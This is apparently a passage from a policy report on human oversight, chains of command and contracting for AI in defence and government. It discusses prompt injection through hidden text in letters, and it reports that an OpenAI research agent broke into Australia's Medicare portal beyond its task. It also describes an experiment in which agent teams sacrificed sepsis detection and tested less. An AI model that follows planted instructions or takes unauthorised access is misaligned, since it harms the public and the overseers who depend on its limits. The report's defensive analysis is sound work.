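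What went wrong in Minab is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part, if any, Claude played in this strike.

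A human decision can mean very different things depending on the time available. One team approving 1,000 targets one after another over 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each, not much more than the Patriot crew had for the Tornado. Ten teams working in parallel would have had a little over 14 minutes per target. There were more than 1,000 targets, so the time for each would have been shorter in both cases.

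The arithmetic cannot show how long anyone spent on the school, because the review process is not public. Planners may have examined many targets weeks before the war and only confirmed them on the day. Other targets may have appeared during the fighting and received much less attention than the average.

Staffing may matter as much as speed. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to achieve results comparable to those of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff. If output stays the same, each remaining person is responsible for about 100 times as many targets. Much of the larger staff's work was probably routine, but some of them may have noticed things like a new playground in a photograph.

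If outdated intelligence was the main cause, more time alone might not have saved the school, because a reviewer who spent 14 minutes on an old image would still not see what had changed. Reviewers would have needed a recent image, or a current list of schools from a source outside the targeting system. They would face the same problem if an enemy tampered with the underlying records.

Early accounts can be too inaccurate to settle this question. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public the airliner in the Vincennes incident was diving outside its normal air corridor, but the inquiry found that it was climbing inside the corridor.

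### Approving what an agent wants to do

Office agents also ask people for approval, usually on much smaller matters, and clicking the approval button can become a habit. If an official properly checks only one request in ten, about nine in ten malicious requests will get through, however skilled the official is.

The description of a request can mislead even a careful reader. The Patriot officer's order to make the launchers ready sounded like a preparation but caused a launch. In the housing ministry, "update contact details" may sound harmless to an official who does not know that the payment system takes bank details from the same record. The request should therefore state the result, such as "future grants will go to a different account", and show the old and new values. The surrounding software should write this text from the actual change, because an attacker who controls the model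 through hidden instructions would also control any description the model writes.

Soldiers had a similar problem with repeated security steps. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* describes tablets that connect soldiers to the US Army's new command system. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division was testing them, said an earlier version made troops repeatedly enter long, complex passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the suppliers to redesign it. Soldiers now log in once, and further security controls run in the background.

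The old design probably gave soldiers a strong reason to leave tablets unlocked or go back to paper. With the new one, anyone who seizes an unlocked tablet may be able to use it until the background controls detect the intruder. The merit of the change depends on those controls, which Axios does not describe in detail. Still, the redesign removed an interruption that took effort from soldiers but required no judgement.

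An agency can treat its agents' requests in the same way. It can let an agent open the current case file without asking, block it from opening any others, and require approval only for payments and changes of bank details. Suppose this reduces an official's approvals from 200 a day to five. At 15 seconds each, 200 approvals take 50 minutes. In the same time, the official can spend ten minutes on each of the five, enough to open the original letter and telephone the applicant.

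Requiring fewer approvals means somebody has to sort actions into harmless and serious ones, and an attacker may find a series of harmless actions that together do damage. This approach is also hard to apply to very fast decisions. After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defence. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, but Hawley writes that such missiles often leave too little time to ask, so the rule in effect took the Patriot out of action.

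### Checks that give the reviewer a better chance

Having people judge a case before they see a system's advice can reduce their reliance on it. They can then compare the recommendation with their own view, and may find something the system missed. This does not protect them completely, since some of the West Point cadets judged first and still followed wrong advice. The errors in that experiment were random, whereas an attacker would choose cases in which the wrong answer looks convincing.

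Judging first also uses up much of the time that AI is supposed to save. An office could limit this step to a random sample of ordinary cases and every decision that would be hard to reverse. The sample would keep staff in practice and show how often their judgments differ from the system's output.

Independent sources protect better against an attack because the attacker has to deceive more than one of them. If a camouflage pattern fools a camera one time in ten and another trick fools a second sensor one time in ten, both fail only one time in 100, provided the failures are unrelated. If one pattern fools both, the second sensor adds no protection. People are independent sources only if they look at separate evidence, and the sailors who agreed that the airliner was descending may not have done so.

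Independent sources for checking a system's output cost money and need working connections. The Defense Science Board found that people tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar routinely shared data, although the necessary links and software were missing. An office has cheaper options. For example, an official who receives a letter with a suspicious bank account can check it by calling a telephone number already on file, which does not depend on the letter.

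A supervisor can keep reviewers attentive by occasionally inserting a false summary or a wrong recommendation among the real ones. The supervisor counts how many of these planted errors the reviewers catch and withdraws the rest before they take effect. Reviewers then see errors often enough to keep looking for them, and the organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch them.

A test needs enough planted errors to give a useful estimate of the share of errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch all of 20 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, compared with about 3% if they catch all of 100. The errors should also resemble those an attacker would cause, since catching spelling mistakes is little evidence that reviewers would spot a false document list. Staff may resent the tests, especially if managers use them to punish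 people.

Armed forces can plant errors in exercises, where missing one does not kill anyone. The Vincennes inquiry recommended that some target drones in missile exercises fly like airliners, close to simulated enemies. That would have been a harder test than the earlier Aegis trials, in which, according to *Machine Failing*, crews could work out roughly when a threat would come, from where and of what type. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley still considers the training too short.

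Better displays help every reviewer without requiring more effort from them. Crowe recommended that the large Aegis screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing of operators. The equivalent for a document assistant would be to show the matching passage from the original letter beside each statement in the summary. But Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that systems that reduce people's mental load can also encourage them to leave judgement to the machine.

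Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once an armed force puts a system into service. Much in the Patriot's history supports this. In *Machine Failing*, Hawley recalls an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. But rules, training and some displays can change later, and the Army and Navy changed them after their accidents.

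Changes made in a hurry need particular care. Commanders introduced the Patriot's standby rule within days of a shootdown to make another less likely, but the rule contributed to the next one. Before adding an approval step to a running system, an organisation should rehearse it with the people who will use it, including what happens when they approve, refuse or do nothing.

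## How does a chain of command help or hinder security?

A reviewer who rejects a bad output stops only that error. If an attacker caused it with hidden text, the same text may soon reach many other staff. How quickly a warning reaches someone who can switch the system off depends on how the organisation has divided the work.

### Systems that copy their offices

In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations design systems that copy their own lines of communication, an idea now known as Conway's law. In *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts*, Kerschbaum and Dachs use it to explain why command-driven organisations adapt slowly to new threats. Such organisations treat change as a single move from one fixed state to another.

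The law also suggests where an attacker might find gaps. Suppose the housing ministry has separate teams for incoming mail, case records and payments. The mail team tests whether the assistant reads letters correctly, and the records team tests whether it can update an address. Neither knows that the payment software takes bank details from the record the assistant updates, so nobody tests whether a letter can redirect a grant. Every team passes its own security review, but the attack works because it crosses the boundaries between them.

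Conway's law suggests an easy check, although it is an observation about design that Kerschbaum and Dachs don't test. An agency can draw one map of the components that exchange data and another of the teams that regularly talk to each other. If two components exchange data but their teams don't regularly talk, somebody should test the connection between the components.

### Are accidents inevitable?

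After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have catastrophic accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene.

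Perrow saw a dilemma for any chain of command. People on the spot need to use their own judgement when parts of a system interact in unforeseen ways, but when the parts are tightly coupled, everyone needs to carry out central orders at once. Perrow doubted that one organisation could do both.

By this reasoning, the housing assistant became more dangerous in its third year partly because it became more tightly coupled. When it only drafted letters, hours passed between its output and any effect. Once it could change bank details itself, a payment might follow within minutes. The ministry could loosen the coupling by delaying every payment to a new account by two days, which would give a slow hierarchy time to act.

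Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators took a more hopeful view. They studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid to learn how organisations that run dangerous technology avoid accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) applied the five principles from this research on "high-reliability organisations" to AI.

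| Principle | What people in such organisations do | What Dietterich wants from AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study near misses and treat a quiet period as a sign of poor vigilance | Watch for anomalies, near misses and side effects |
| Reluctance to simplify | Keep varied experts and review each other's work critically | Combine different models, so that one model's error matters less |
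| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group that always knows what is going on | Behave in ways the human team can understand and predict |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise improvising when surprised | Plan together with people as events unfold |
| Under-specified structures | Let anyone raise an alarm and halt operations, and spread news of problems widely | Route each problem to the person with the right expertise |

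The last principle directly addresses Perrow's dilemma. Managers keep their roles and stay available, but expertise matters more than rank when something looks wrong, and the person who sees the danger may stop the work without asking permission.

Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot reach this standard. South Wales Police used face recognition at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding warrants, but there were also 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were wrong. Dietterich thinks a police force could cope with this through careful procedures, such as having people check every alarm, but that a lone officer with a face-recognising body camera could not do so while confronting someone who may be armed.

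Research on high reliability focused on organisations with good records, so it cannot show whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. Sailors on a carrier also see at once when a landing goes wrong, whereas a false summary may go unnoticed in a case file for months. Dietterich adds no new data but cites Paul Scharre's report that the US Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes shot down an airliner.

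Dietterich also proposes that AI systems should watch the human team for overconfidence or complacency, and have the power to halt operations. An attacker who could fool such a monitor could stop an air defence battery without firing at it. Any power to halt a system carries this risk, and how serious it is depends on what the organisation can do while the system is off.

### How practice drifts away from the rules

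On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. A radar aircraft was controlling the airspace at the time. Scott Snook, an Army officer, examined the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000).

The written procedures should have kept the aircraft apart. Fighters were to sweep the area before anyone else entered, and aircraft inside it were to use a common radio frequency and identification code. But the Army helicopter crews often entered before the sweep, stayed on a different frequency and transmitted the wrong code for the area. The fighter pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones, and nobody on the radar aircraft stopped them.

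Snook calls the underlying process practical drift. Each unit slowly adapts the rules to its own work, and the changes seem sensible because nothing goes wrong. This becomes dangerous when units suddenly depend on each other and each assumes that the others still follow the original rules.

An office that uses AI can drift in the same way. Suppose the ministry's rules require caseworkers to open the original letter before they accept a summary. After a year of good summaries, one office stops opening the letters. The payments office relies on the rule and skips its own check. Both offices now work faster, but a false summary passes through both. The authorising official, who accepted the system's risk partly because of that rule, has no reason to think anything has changed.

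Armies have more drills and written doctrine than almost any other organisation, but these did not prevent the accident. An inspector who only reads the procedures will not detect that practice has drifted from them. It helps more to watch people at work and to ask neighbouring offices what each believes the other checks.

### From the clerk to the off switch

Suppose a clerk in the housing ministry notices that a summary lists a tenancy agreement the applicant never sent. The clerk can reject the summary, but cannot tell whether the model made an ordinary mistake or followed hidden instructions.

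The clerk tells a team leader, who can ask the team to stop trusting summaries for the day. The team leader sends a report to the IT service desk. The desk has a category for wrong output but none for a suspected attack, so the report joins a queue of complaints about quality. Two days later it reaches the programme office, which runs the assistant and manages the supplier. Staff there ask the supplier whether other letters contain similar text, and the supplier finds 30.

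The programme office then has to tell the security team and the authorising official. The official can withdraw the permission to operate, but first wants to know what will happen to the grants. Only the head of the housing service can decide whether caseworkers should go back to reading every letter themselves. If each of these six handovers takes half a working day on average, the assistant runs for three working days after the clerk's discovery and, at 400 letters a day, handles another 1,200.

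In an army, a corporal might notice that a drone's image model detects no vehicles in a wood where a patrol has just seen some. The corporal's commander can immediately order the unit to stop relying on the model, but has no authority over a neighbouring brigade that may be using the same one.

Several people therefore hold a part of the power to stop a system. The details differ between countries and contracts, but a common division looks like this:

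| Who | What they can stop | What they often lack |
|---|---|---|
| Commander or head of service | Reliance on the system in their own operation | Knowledge of the technical fault, and authority over other units |
| Programme office | Connections, settings and updates | The right to interrupt an operation |
| Vendor | The model, or the service it hosts | Knowledge of what an error or an outage would cost |
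| Authorising official | Permission to run on official networks | Early news of the problem, and staff to do the work by hand |

When responsibilities are divided this way, everyone can reasonably wait for someone else. The programme office waits for proof from the vendor, the vendor waits for permission from its customer, and the authorising official waits for a recommendation from the programme office.

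A ministry could shorten the chain of approval by separating the power to pause an AI assistant from the power to resume it. Any caseworker could stop the assistant from sending mail or changing records for two hours while a duty officer reviews the case. After a confirmed attack, only the authorising official, with advice from the programme office, could restart it. A two-hour pause would do little harm at a housing ministry but might be fatal for an air defence unit, so the unit would instead make a practised switch to another sensor or to manual control.

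### What a hierarchy filters and what it supplies

Warnings can get lost at each level of a hierarchy. If five managers in a row each pass on 80% of the warnings they receive, only about a third reach the top (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). People drop warnings that look trivial or reflect badly on the office. Some warnings get through in writing, as in a 2025 Army memo about flaws in a new command system. A senior official's rank can also weaken a control, as may have happened when the head of CISA asked subordinates for access to ChatGPT.

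But an organisation without any filter would send its leaders too many reports. If each of 1,000 employees reports one odd output a month, about 50 reports arrive every working day, most of them about ordinary mistakes. Somebody has to sort them, because a director who received them all would soon stop reading.

Hierarchies also have advantages that looser organisations find hard to match. Soldiers drill for the loss of their equipment, and written doctrine sets out what to use instead. A single order can reach thousands of people who will obey it. One rule restrained the Patriot batteries after their second mistaken shot in 2003, and Eindhoven could block public AI models for its whole staff. Both responses were fast and blunt, and they came after someone at the top had learned of the problem.

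A chain of command works better for sending a stop order down than for passing a faint warning up. An agency can give warnings a separate route, such as a security desk that any employee can contact directly, while still sending orders through the chain.

### The people between developers and users

When an organisation buys a model, somebody has to fit it into the existing software and procedures. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) calls these people integrators. It examines AI that would advise leaders on whether to go to war, where a mistake matters far more than in most offices. The integrators have to understand developers who know little about military work and users who know little about software. Integrators in other organisations are in much the same position.

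The people who connect a system's design to its users go unnoticed as long as their work goes well. When something fails, according to Müller and colleagues, people blame the design or the user and overlook whoever connected the two. Their example is the Japanese naval codes of 1942. American codebreakers suspected that "AF" meant Midway Island, so they broadcast a false report that Midway was short of water. The Japanese then sent a message that AF was short of water. Repeated use of the same codeword had exposed the plan, and better-trained users would have changed the codeword.

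The same division can suppress warnings. The users of a high-level military system are ministers and generals, who outrank the integrators and can overrule them. Some integrators are outside consultants whom a user can dismiss. Müller and colleagues warn that such imbalances may lead integrators to keep quiet about faults. Testing is also harder, because a system with five powerful users, who leave when the government changes, gives few chances to compare versions.

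Müller and colleagues also rate how well developers, integrators and users usually handle ten aspects of responsible work. Integrators get the lowest rating on only one aspect, emergency response, which means having a plan for when things go wrong and colleagues with whom to discuss it. Developers get the lowest rating there too. The ratings are informed opinion based on the three researchers' experience of advising technical experts, not the results of a survey. If the ratings are right, the people who know best how to disconnect a system safely often have no plan for doing so.

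One recommendation is to treat integrators as holders of safety-critical posts instead of junior technicians, with compulsory training, suitable contracts and regular discussions with users. The effects of these measures have not yet been measured. The advice on contracts seems the most useful for security, because a consultant who can lose the job for reporting bad news has a good reason to delay reporting it.

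Soldiers and civilian developers improve Ukraine's Delta system together in short cycles, relying less on go-betweens. The system combines data from drones, satellites, other sensors and human sources into one picture of the battlefield. Kerschbaum and Dachs contrast it with traditional military systems, which separate offices develop slowly and which are hard to connect. In Conway's terms, Delta's developers talk to its users, so a soldier's complaint passes through few people before it reaches someone who can change the software.

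That is a good reason to expect faster repairs, but Kerschbaum and Dachs give no figures for how quickly Delta's developers fix weaknesses or how often attacks on Delta succeed. A shared picture also spreads any false entry to all its users. Ukraine's circumstances are unusual because its soldiers have an urgent reason to report faults and an enemy who exposes them. A peacetime ministry would have to create that pressure through exercises. It could more easily copy the short path by giving each office a named developer to call and recording the hours between a report and its repair.

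### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had not deployed the agent, so the case shows little about how agencies supervise their own AI systems. It does provide an unusually detailed record of how a warning is passed on.

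In November, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the events in Australian time. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

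Nobody in Canberra noticed when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health statistics portal. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not mention it, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

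OpenAI emailed Services Australia's mailbox for security tips from the public at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September. Staff checked the mailbox once a day but missed the message that Thursday. They found it at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, 35 and a half hours after it arrived. On Monday they began to verify the flaw and secure the system, and the head of information security alerted other technology managers. On Tuesday staff confirmed the flaw, and the agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence service, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

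News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 54 days, OpenAI had not documented what its agent had done. For at least another 29, OpenAI knew and did not tell the agency. The news then took nine days, about a tenth of the total, to move up the government's own hierarchy. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's delay, but also said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

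Part of the nine-day delay was reasonable. Technical staff were right to start the repair before ministers knew, and it made sense to check the claim before alarming anyone. The delay mattered more for other agencies. Albanese said that three more public systems might have been affected, according to Mynavi News. Staff responsible for those systems could have started looking for problems earlier if they had been told.

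The handling of the mailbox is the clearest organisational fault. Services Australia had a security operations centre that worked around the clock, and its analysts spent Monday night on the case. Yet the message waited in a mailbox covered by a separate routine of daily checks. A daily check may be adequate for an unexploited flaw found by a researcher, but a report that an outsider's agent has already been inside the server should go straight to the night shift.

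OpenAI's choice of channel is partly defensible, because the agency itself provided that address for reporting security flaws. But OpenAI's chief executive was about to meet the deputy prime minister, so the company had other ways to reach the government. Anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it during the 87 days between the breach and the start of the repair.

### A proposed reporting programme for US forces

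The US House Armed Services Committee has proposed a central programme, under one designated official, for the Defense Department to report, track, analyse and correct AI incidents (Section 1501 of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). The law firm Wiley notes in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that the US government has no comparable programme.

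The draft defines an incident to include unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, a serious loss of performance, and events that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The programme would therefore collect near misses, as high-reliability organisations do. It would also accept reports of weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Because the definition does not require an attacker, a soldier could report an odd output without knowing its cause.

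The designated official would sort reports by whether they need a response from the whole department, one programme or a local unit. For the most serious group, the department would have to write a corrective plan and confirm that any fixes were in place before continuing to use the system. A report can therefore lead to a system being stopped, but only after the official has put it in the most serious group. The draft requires "prompt" reporting but doesn't set a limit in hours.

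Soldiers, civilian employees and contractors could report through a protected channel. If someone reports in good faith, the department could not punish them "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley observes that this may reassure contractors less than they hoped. A contractor who reports having connected an agent to the wrong folder could not be punished for the report, but might still be punished for the mistake. Wiley also expects that some companies may hesitate to share unfinished models if they become subject to such broad reporting.

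The programme covers AI systems within the department. It might not cover a case like the Australian one, in which an outside company's agent enters a government server, unless the department counts the portal's weakness as part of an AI system. The programme alone would also not make the outside company report sooner.

Section 1502 of the bill addresses divided authority. It lists five offices that share responsibility for cybersecurity, including the chief information officer, the principal cyber adviser and the head of US Cyber Command. The secretary would have to review their roles and name one official accountable for the security of the department's networks. But the secretary could not change duties that a law expressly requires, so only Congress could remove overlaps in those duties.

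The Senate committee's version would go further by creating an under secretary for cyber, information and networks who would also be chief information officer and principal cyber adviser, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. One person would then hold two of the five posts. Having a single accountable official makes it clear who should receive warnings, but it slows work if every decision has to wait for that person.

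None of this was law at the beginning of December 2026. The House passed its bill, including the reporting programme, on 22 July, but the Senate could not begin debate on its own version (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards attaching the defence bill to a year-end spending package (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Negotiators had not yet released a text, so it was uncertain whether the programme would survive.

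### What happened when a team of agents had a safety lead

Naming one responsible person is an old remedy, and *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar on AI agents. Claude models were asked to write a program that decided which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The task set safety against cost, with instructions to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

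Sepsis affected 28 of the 100 patients, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treating 27 people at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs $1,445 per patient, which made it impossible to meet both goals. The experiment measured which goal the agents gave up.

When the most capable model, Mythos Preview, was used, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs built by a team of nine agents than for programs built by one agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's ability therefore did not predict how it would behave in a team.

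Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. The team had one manager and eight programmers, each of whom had a separate module. The team tested the finished program less often than a single agent did, discovered harm less often, and was less likely to fix the harm it found. Averaged over the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 percentage points, but it fell to 4 points after statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

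In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and named one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. Naming a safety lead alone raised it by 26 points on average, though the effect varied between models.

Some obvious alternatives did not reliably close the gap, including mutual review, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system, and requiring programmers to refer concerns to the manager. The last result is especially relevant to a chain of command. The manager could read the files but had no tools for editing them, and so had to send the work back down, whereas the safety lead could both find and repair a problem.

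There are reasons to expect something similar among people. Psychologists described diffusion of responsibility in bystanders in 1968, and the clerk's warning in the housing ministry also passes between people who each look after one part of the system.

But the experiment used only Claude models, and people differ from them in ways that matter here. The agents accepted the lead's authority because their instructions told them to. A human safety officer who rewrote another department's work would meet resistance, and most safety officers can only make recommendations. The agents also had no careers to protect. An officer who holds the post for three years may come to treat it as a formality, and colleagues may stop looking for problems because they consider that the officer's job. The runs were too short to reveal either effect.

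A ministry could test this by naming safety leads in a random half of its offices, giving them the power to pause the assistant, and planting the same false summaries in every office. It would need to run the trial for at least a year to see whether attention fades. The trial should also include attempts to deceive the leads, since nobody in the agent experiment tried to attack the team.

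## What security can a public buyer obtain by contract?

A supplier is outside the buyer's chain of command. A general can order a brigade to stop relying on a model, but cannot order the company that made it to hand over logs or postpone an update. The company only has to do what the law and the contract require, and laws often take effect late. For example, the European Union's duties for makers of high-risk AI do not start until December 2027.

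The contract also matters more for AI than for software that an agency installs and keeps, because agencies mostly rent AI. GAO, which audits for the US Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that most of the AI contracts it examined in depth were for services. A rented model usually runs on someone else's machines, and the agency only sends text and gets text back. Unless the agency has negotiated the right to do so, it usually cannot inspect the model, read the full logs, attack the service to test it, or keep the version it has approved.

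### The terms and the failures they prevent

Suppose the housing ministry buys its document assistant from an integrator, which builds it around another company's model and runs it on a third company's servers. In September 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other US federal agencies, issued a standard clause that the ministry could borrow from. The clause covers subcontractors, model changes, security incidents, and the return and deletion of data, according to The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

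The ministry should first ban the supplier, by contract, from training its models on what officials type. Otherwise, an applicant's income could end up in a model that other customers use. The Pentagon's new rules for AI coding tools require a contractual guarantee against such training, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The ministry should also settle who may use the outputs. The US disaster agency FEMA could not share an AI system's damage assessments with its federal and state partners because it had not obtained the data rights to do so when it awarded the contract.

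If a clerk finds hidden text in a letter, the ministry needs the AI assistant's logs to find other letters that use the same trick. Without a contractual right to those logs, the ministry depends on the supplier's willingness to share them and on whether the supplier still has them. The Pentagon's rules require suppliers to let designated officials audit and monitor the use of AI tools.

A supplier can replace the model behind a service overnight. The ministry's test results then describe a model it no longer uses, and the new one may follow hidden instructions that the old one ignored. Advance notice of model changes lets the ministry repeat its tests, provided the old version stays available in the meantime. Contracts are often vague about such changes. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) treats it as an open question whether retraining or a new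 version is ordinary maintenance or a change outside the scope of the contract.

A model can also perform worse over time without changing. GAO warns of "model drift", a decline in reliability over time, and notes that AI systems, as federal law defines them, keep learning from new data. Many language models do not keep learning in this way. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit by Anthropic, records unrebutted evidence that the company's Claude models are static once deployed. But a static model can become less reliable when the letters, forms or enemy vehicles it has to recognise change. A notice of changes to the model would not reveal this, so the buyer also needs the right to keep testing.

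FEMA could not require the supplier of a planning tool to test it after the award, because it had bought the tool through an existing contract to meet its deadlines. Under guidance from the White House budget office, agencies should test with data the supplier cannot see, since a supplier who has seen the test data can prepare the model for it. The contract should also expressly permit simulated attacks, because a supplier's standard terms may forbid them.

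An incident notice clause requires the supplier to report breaches on its side, which the ministry cannot detect. The clause should set a deadline in hours and name a recipient who is always on duty, so that a warning does not sit in a mailbox as OpenAI's did in Australia. The clause binds only suppliers, so it would probably not have covered the Medicare breach.

These promises give the buyer little protection if they bind only the integrator. An integrator can promise to report a model change within a day, but can do so only if the model's developer tells it in time. The GSA clause requires contractors to pass certain duties on to subcontractors that handle government data, and holds contractors responsible even where they do not control the model.

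Exit terms oblige the supplier to return the ministry's data in a usable form and then delete its own copies. Eindhoven, whose staff had uploaded documents to public chatbots, could only ask OpenAI to delete them. A buyer that cannot leave also has little power to insist on security. GAO describes a proposal to charge the US Army about $300,000 a year per vehicle for the AI in a new combat vehicle, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army refused, but refusing would have been much harder if it had already depended on the software.

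The GSA clause also has a gap, since it may not cover a chatbot that a supplier adds to other software. The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that GSA narrowed the clause after complaints from industry. It applies to new solicitations from 19 October 2026, but only where a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of the model. In one purchase that GAO examined, the supplier of software for tracking building maintenance had added a chatbot that GSA never asked for. An official might well call such a chatbot incidental, which would exempt it from the clause even if it can search the agency's records.

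### What auditors found in 44 contracts

For its audit of April 2026, GAO chose 13 AI acquisitions at GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. It read 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies had awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. Officials at these four agencies and the Department of Commerce all described difficulties in six areas:

- finding technical experts
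- protecting government data and securing rights to intellectual property
- buying at the speed at which AI changes
- defining requirements and contract terms
- testing before and after the award
- understanding prices and total costs

A shortage of experts makes it harder for a public buyer to choose and supervise suppliers. A contractual right to read logs or run tests gives no protection if nobody on the buyer's side can use it. Officials at Veterans Affairs struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier for an AI system that helps assess benefit claims. At CISA, the team that buys a tool for detecting network anomalies relies on specialists to supervise the supplier, but officials reported trouble getting data scientists and cybersecurity experts.

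Vague contracts were an old problem. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2021) found that the contracts for three of five weapons programmes contained no cybersecurity requirements at award. The early contracts for Maven, an AI programme, also lacked well-defined requirements, as the Pentagon wanted the new capability quickly. Officials then found they could not hold suppliers to weekly deliveries. They have since added performance measures to follow-on contracts. They also held a two-day meeting on data rights, but still wanted more training afterwards.

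None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI, because none of their policies required it. Veterans Affairs retired a suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 without documenting the lessons, although it was buying several others for the same purpose. FEMA staff noticed that their damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but wrote nothing down, and FEMA renewed the contract for another year and later retired the system. Such gaps weaken security because a new official who does not know a model's usual errors cannot recognise an unusual one.

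GAO recommended that the four agencies require their staff to collect these lessons, including useful contract clauses, and all four agreed. The audit is good evidence that federal buyers often lacked rights they later needed, although its 13 cases are not a representative sample and GAO relied heavily on interviews. GAO did not trace any attack or leak to a missing clause, so the audit does not show how much harm resulted.

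### What US defence law now requires

Two sections of the December 2025 defence act deal with these gaps at the Pentagon. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), which covers the department's own conduct, required a department-wide policy on AI security by 16 June 2026. The policy has to address prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction, tampering and supply-chain attacks, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The department also had to report to Congress by 31 August on its current practices and the risks from unauthorised AI software.

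U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Department of Defense to write a security framework and then change its purchasing rules so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it must follow the framework. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, should give protection similar to that of national security networks. Ferraro writes in *CMMC For AI?* (2026) that the framework will also become part of the certification scheme for defence contractors, and expects it to influence standards well beyond defence.

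Section 1513 sets a deadline for a progress report but not for the framework itself. It requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, so the eventual rules could be mild. By early December 2026 the Pentagon did not appear to have published the section 1512 policy or the section 1513 framework, though it may have issued either internally.

The department has published rules on narrower subjects, including the instruction on AI coding tools, which took effect on 8 September. Besides the guarantees on training and audits, the instruction requires teams to record which models and versions they used, and allows non-public information only in approved tools on the department's own systems. MeriTalk's account does not connect the instruction with section 1512.

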